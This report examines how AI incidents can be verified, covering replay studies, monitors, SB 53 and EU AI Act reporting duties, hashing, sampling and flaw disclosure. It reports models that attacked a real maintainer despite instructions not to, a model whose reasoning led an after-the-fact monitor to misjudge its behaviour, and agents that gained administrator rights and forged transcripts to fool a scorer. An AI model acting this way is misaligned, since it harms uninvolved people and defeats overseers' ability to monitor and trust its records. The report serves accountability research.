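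Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model in a simulation from just before the attack and edited the summary of its earlier work. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked in every sample. When they asked it separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

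Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

A replay is the closest thing an AI incident has to a proof of concept. It shows what a model tends to do in a given situation, but not that the events in the log happened. It also requires access to the model, and METR did not have access to OpenAI's internal model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their comparisons for that reason.

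Kumari calls the October publications a "joint review" but later describes Anthropic's analysis as separate. The two teams analyzed the same transcripts separately but discussed their findings as they worked. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about how to interpret the transcripts, but not independent evidence that the transcripts are accurate.

The second analysis was still useful because its tests differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic's replay figures make Mythos 5 look like an exception. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where the models themselves had said an attack would harm real people. Both results can be right, but anyone who saw only Anthropic's figures might think the problem was confined to one model.

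The two organisations also emphasised different safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour in an earlier incident, as Anthropic had reported in September. The model's reasoning had led a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards to classify the behaviour as having no real stakes. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught it. A claim about "internal systems" is hard to assess unless the company specifies which ones.

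### Confidential reports to authorities

All of this access was voluntary. Two laws now require some companies to report serious incidents to a government, though neither requires them to tell the public.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most computationally demanding models | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
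| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents", mostly ones involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
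| What the public sees | Anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 | No general duty to publish |
| In force | Since January 2026 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Article 73 of the EU law sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The EU planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026 but has moved to delay them.

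Neither law clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no deaths or injuries. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The forged transcripts might qualify, since ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than their developer, and that their small trials did not make a catastrophe more likely.

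The EU duty may depend on a small minority of the agents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. That could rule out the internal model that 95% of the agents used and leave only GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

An outsider cannot easily find out how OpenAI or the authorities answered these questions, because California exempts individual reports from its public records law. Confidential reporting can still make a company's account more reliable. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to report an incident or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and an employee who has seen the logs can give a second account of what happened. But an authority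 that receives only the company's summary has no independent evidence, so the existence of a report does not confirm what it says.

### Which practices carry over

The practices that make software flaws checkable can help with AI incidents, but each one leaves something important to trust.

| Practice | What it could show about an incident | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication deadline | Whether the company published its account on time | The evidence itself, if the company refuses and nobody else has a copy |
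| Hash commitment | That nobody changed the logs after a given date | Whether the logs are complete, were true when written, and mean what the company thinks |
| Checked sample | How often the company's judgements are right across a defined set of records | Anything the company left out of the set |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a public program gives the stated result when run on the hidden logs | Whether the logs are genuine, and any question a program cannot answer |
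| Limited circle | That recipients found traces of the same attack in their own records | What the AI did, unless recipients also see the company's logs |

Disclosure deadlines work for software because the finder can publish without the vendor's permission. For an AI incident, a company could give an outside investigator a similar right by contract, for example to publish after 60 days even if the two sides disagree on the wording. Without that right, readers may notice when publication promised "in the coming weeks" is delayed, but the investigator can't publish without the company's permission.

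METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered old messages on the message board, but could not rule it out. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. If OpenAI had hashed the board every hour and stored the hashes with someone else, METR could have checked that the messages from 8 to 13 July were unchanged. Hashing would not have exposed the forged commands, because those entries were already false when the system recorded them. For logs with customers' data, a company could hash each conversation separately with its own random value, so that it could delete one and the rest could still be checked.

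Sampling carries over best to AI incidents. In its February accusation against three Chinese companies, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges. A reviewer who read a random sample of 400, or 0.0025% of them, could estimate the share that really looked like copying to within about five percentage points. The reviewer would also need a way to test whether the list was complete, as METR did with the message board.

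A zero-knowledge proof might help settle disputes about how much of an attack was automated. Anthropic could make a cryptographic commitment to the GTG-1002 logs, then prove how many messages came from a person and how many actions the model took between them, without revealing any of the text. This would give a count instead of a vague percentage, but it could not show whether a short human message was a routine approval or the decision that shaped the attack.

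Private sharing is most useful when recipients have their own records. Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's account with its own server logs, and GitHub could look up the fake accounts. But a person who receives a fraudulent message written by AI usually has only the message, and cannot tell from it which model was used.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending coordinated disclosure to AI systems, with a standard report for flaws that include safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities. It also calls on companies to run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Without that promise, researchers may risk losing their accounts or being sued, because many companies' terms of use forbid the kind of testing that finds such flaws.

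They also propose a centre that would pass reports to every company that may be affected, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other models. CERT/CC does similar work for software.

These proposals give evidence to people outside the company, but showing that a trick gets past a model's safeguards does not show that anyone has used it against a real target.

AI flaws are also harder to reproduce than software flaws. A model can refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth, so a report needs to give the success rate and the exact model version. The company may change or retire that version before anyone else can test it. Retraining may only make a flaw rarer, and then there is no clear moment, like the release of a patch, when publishing the details becomes safe.

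### Privacy, cost and independence

The transcripts from the best-documented incidents of 2026 were among the easiest to share with outsiders because they came from tests. To investigate misuse by customers, an outsider would have to read what people typed in private, including people who had done nothing wrong. Limiting unredacted access to a few researchers, as UK AISI and Anthropic did, reduces the intrusion, and random sampling reduces it further, but neither removes it. A company can also use privacy as an excuse to refuse access.

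Money and staff time are also serious obstacles. Besides the $400,000 in credits, METR's work took up the time of nine OpenAI researchers during an emergency. A small company could not easily provide these resources, and few incidents would justify them. A smaller review could address one narrow question, such as how many victims had confirmed a break-in.

Few organisations can investigate these incidents. METR investigated OpenAI's, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's, and will also review UK AISI's. If its methods have a weakness, all three reviews may share it. METR also depends on companies inviting it back. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from letting outsiders in had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

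A law could give investigators a right of access, so they would not need an invitation. It would also have to specify which logs companies must keep, because a company that expects investigators might otherwise record less.
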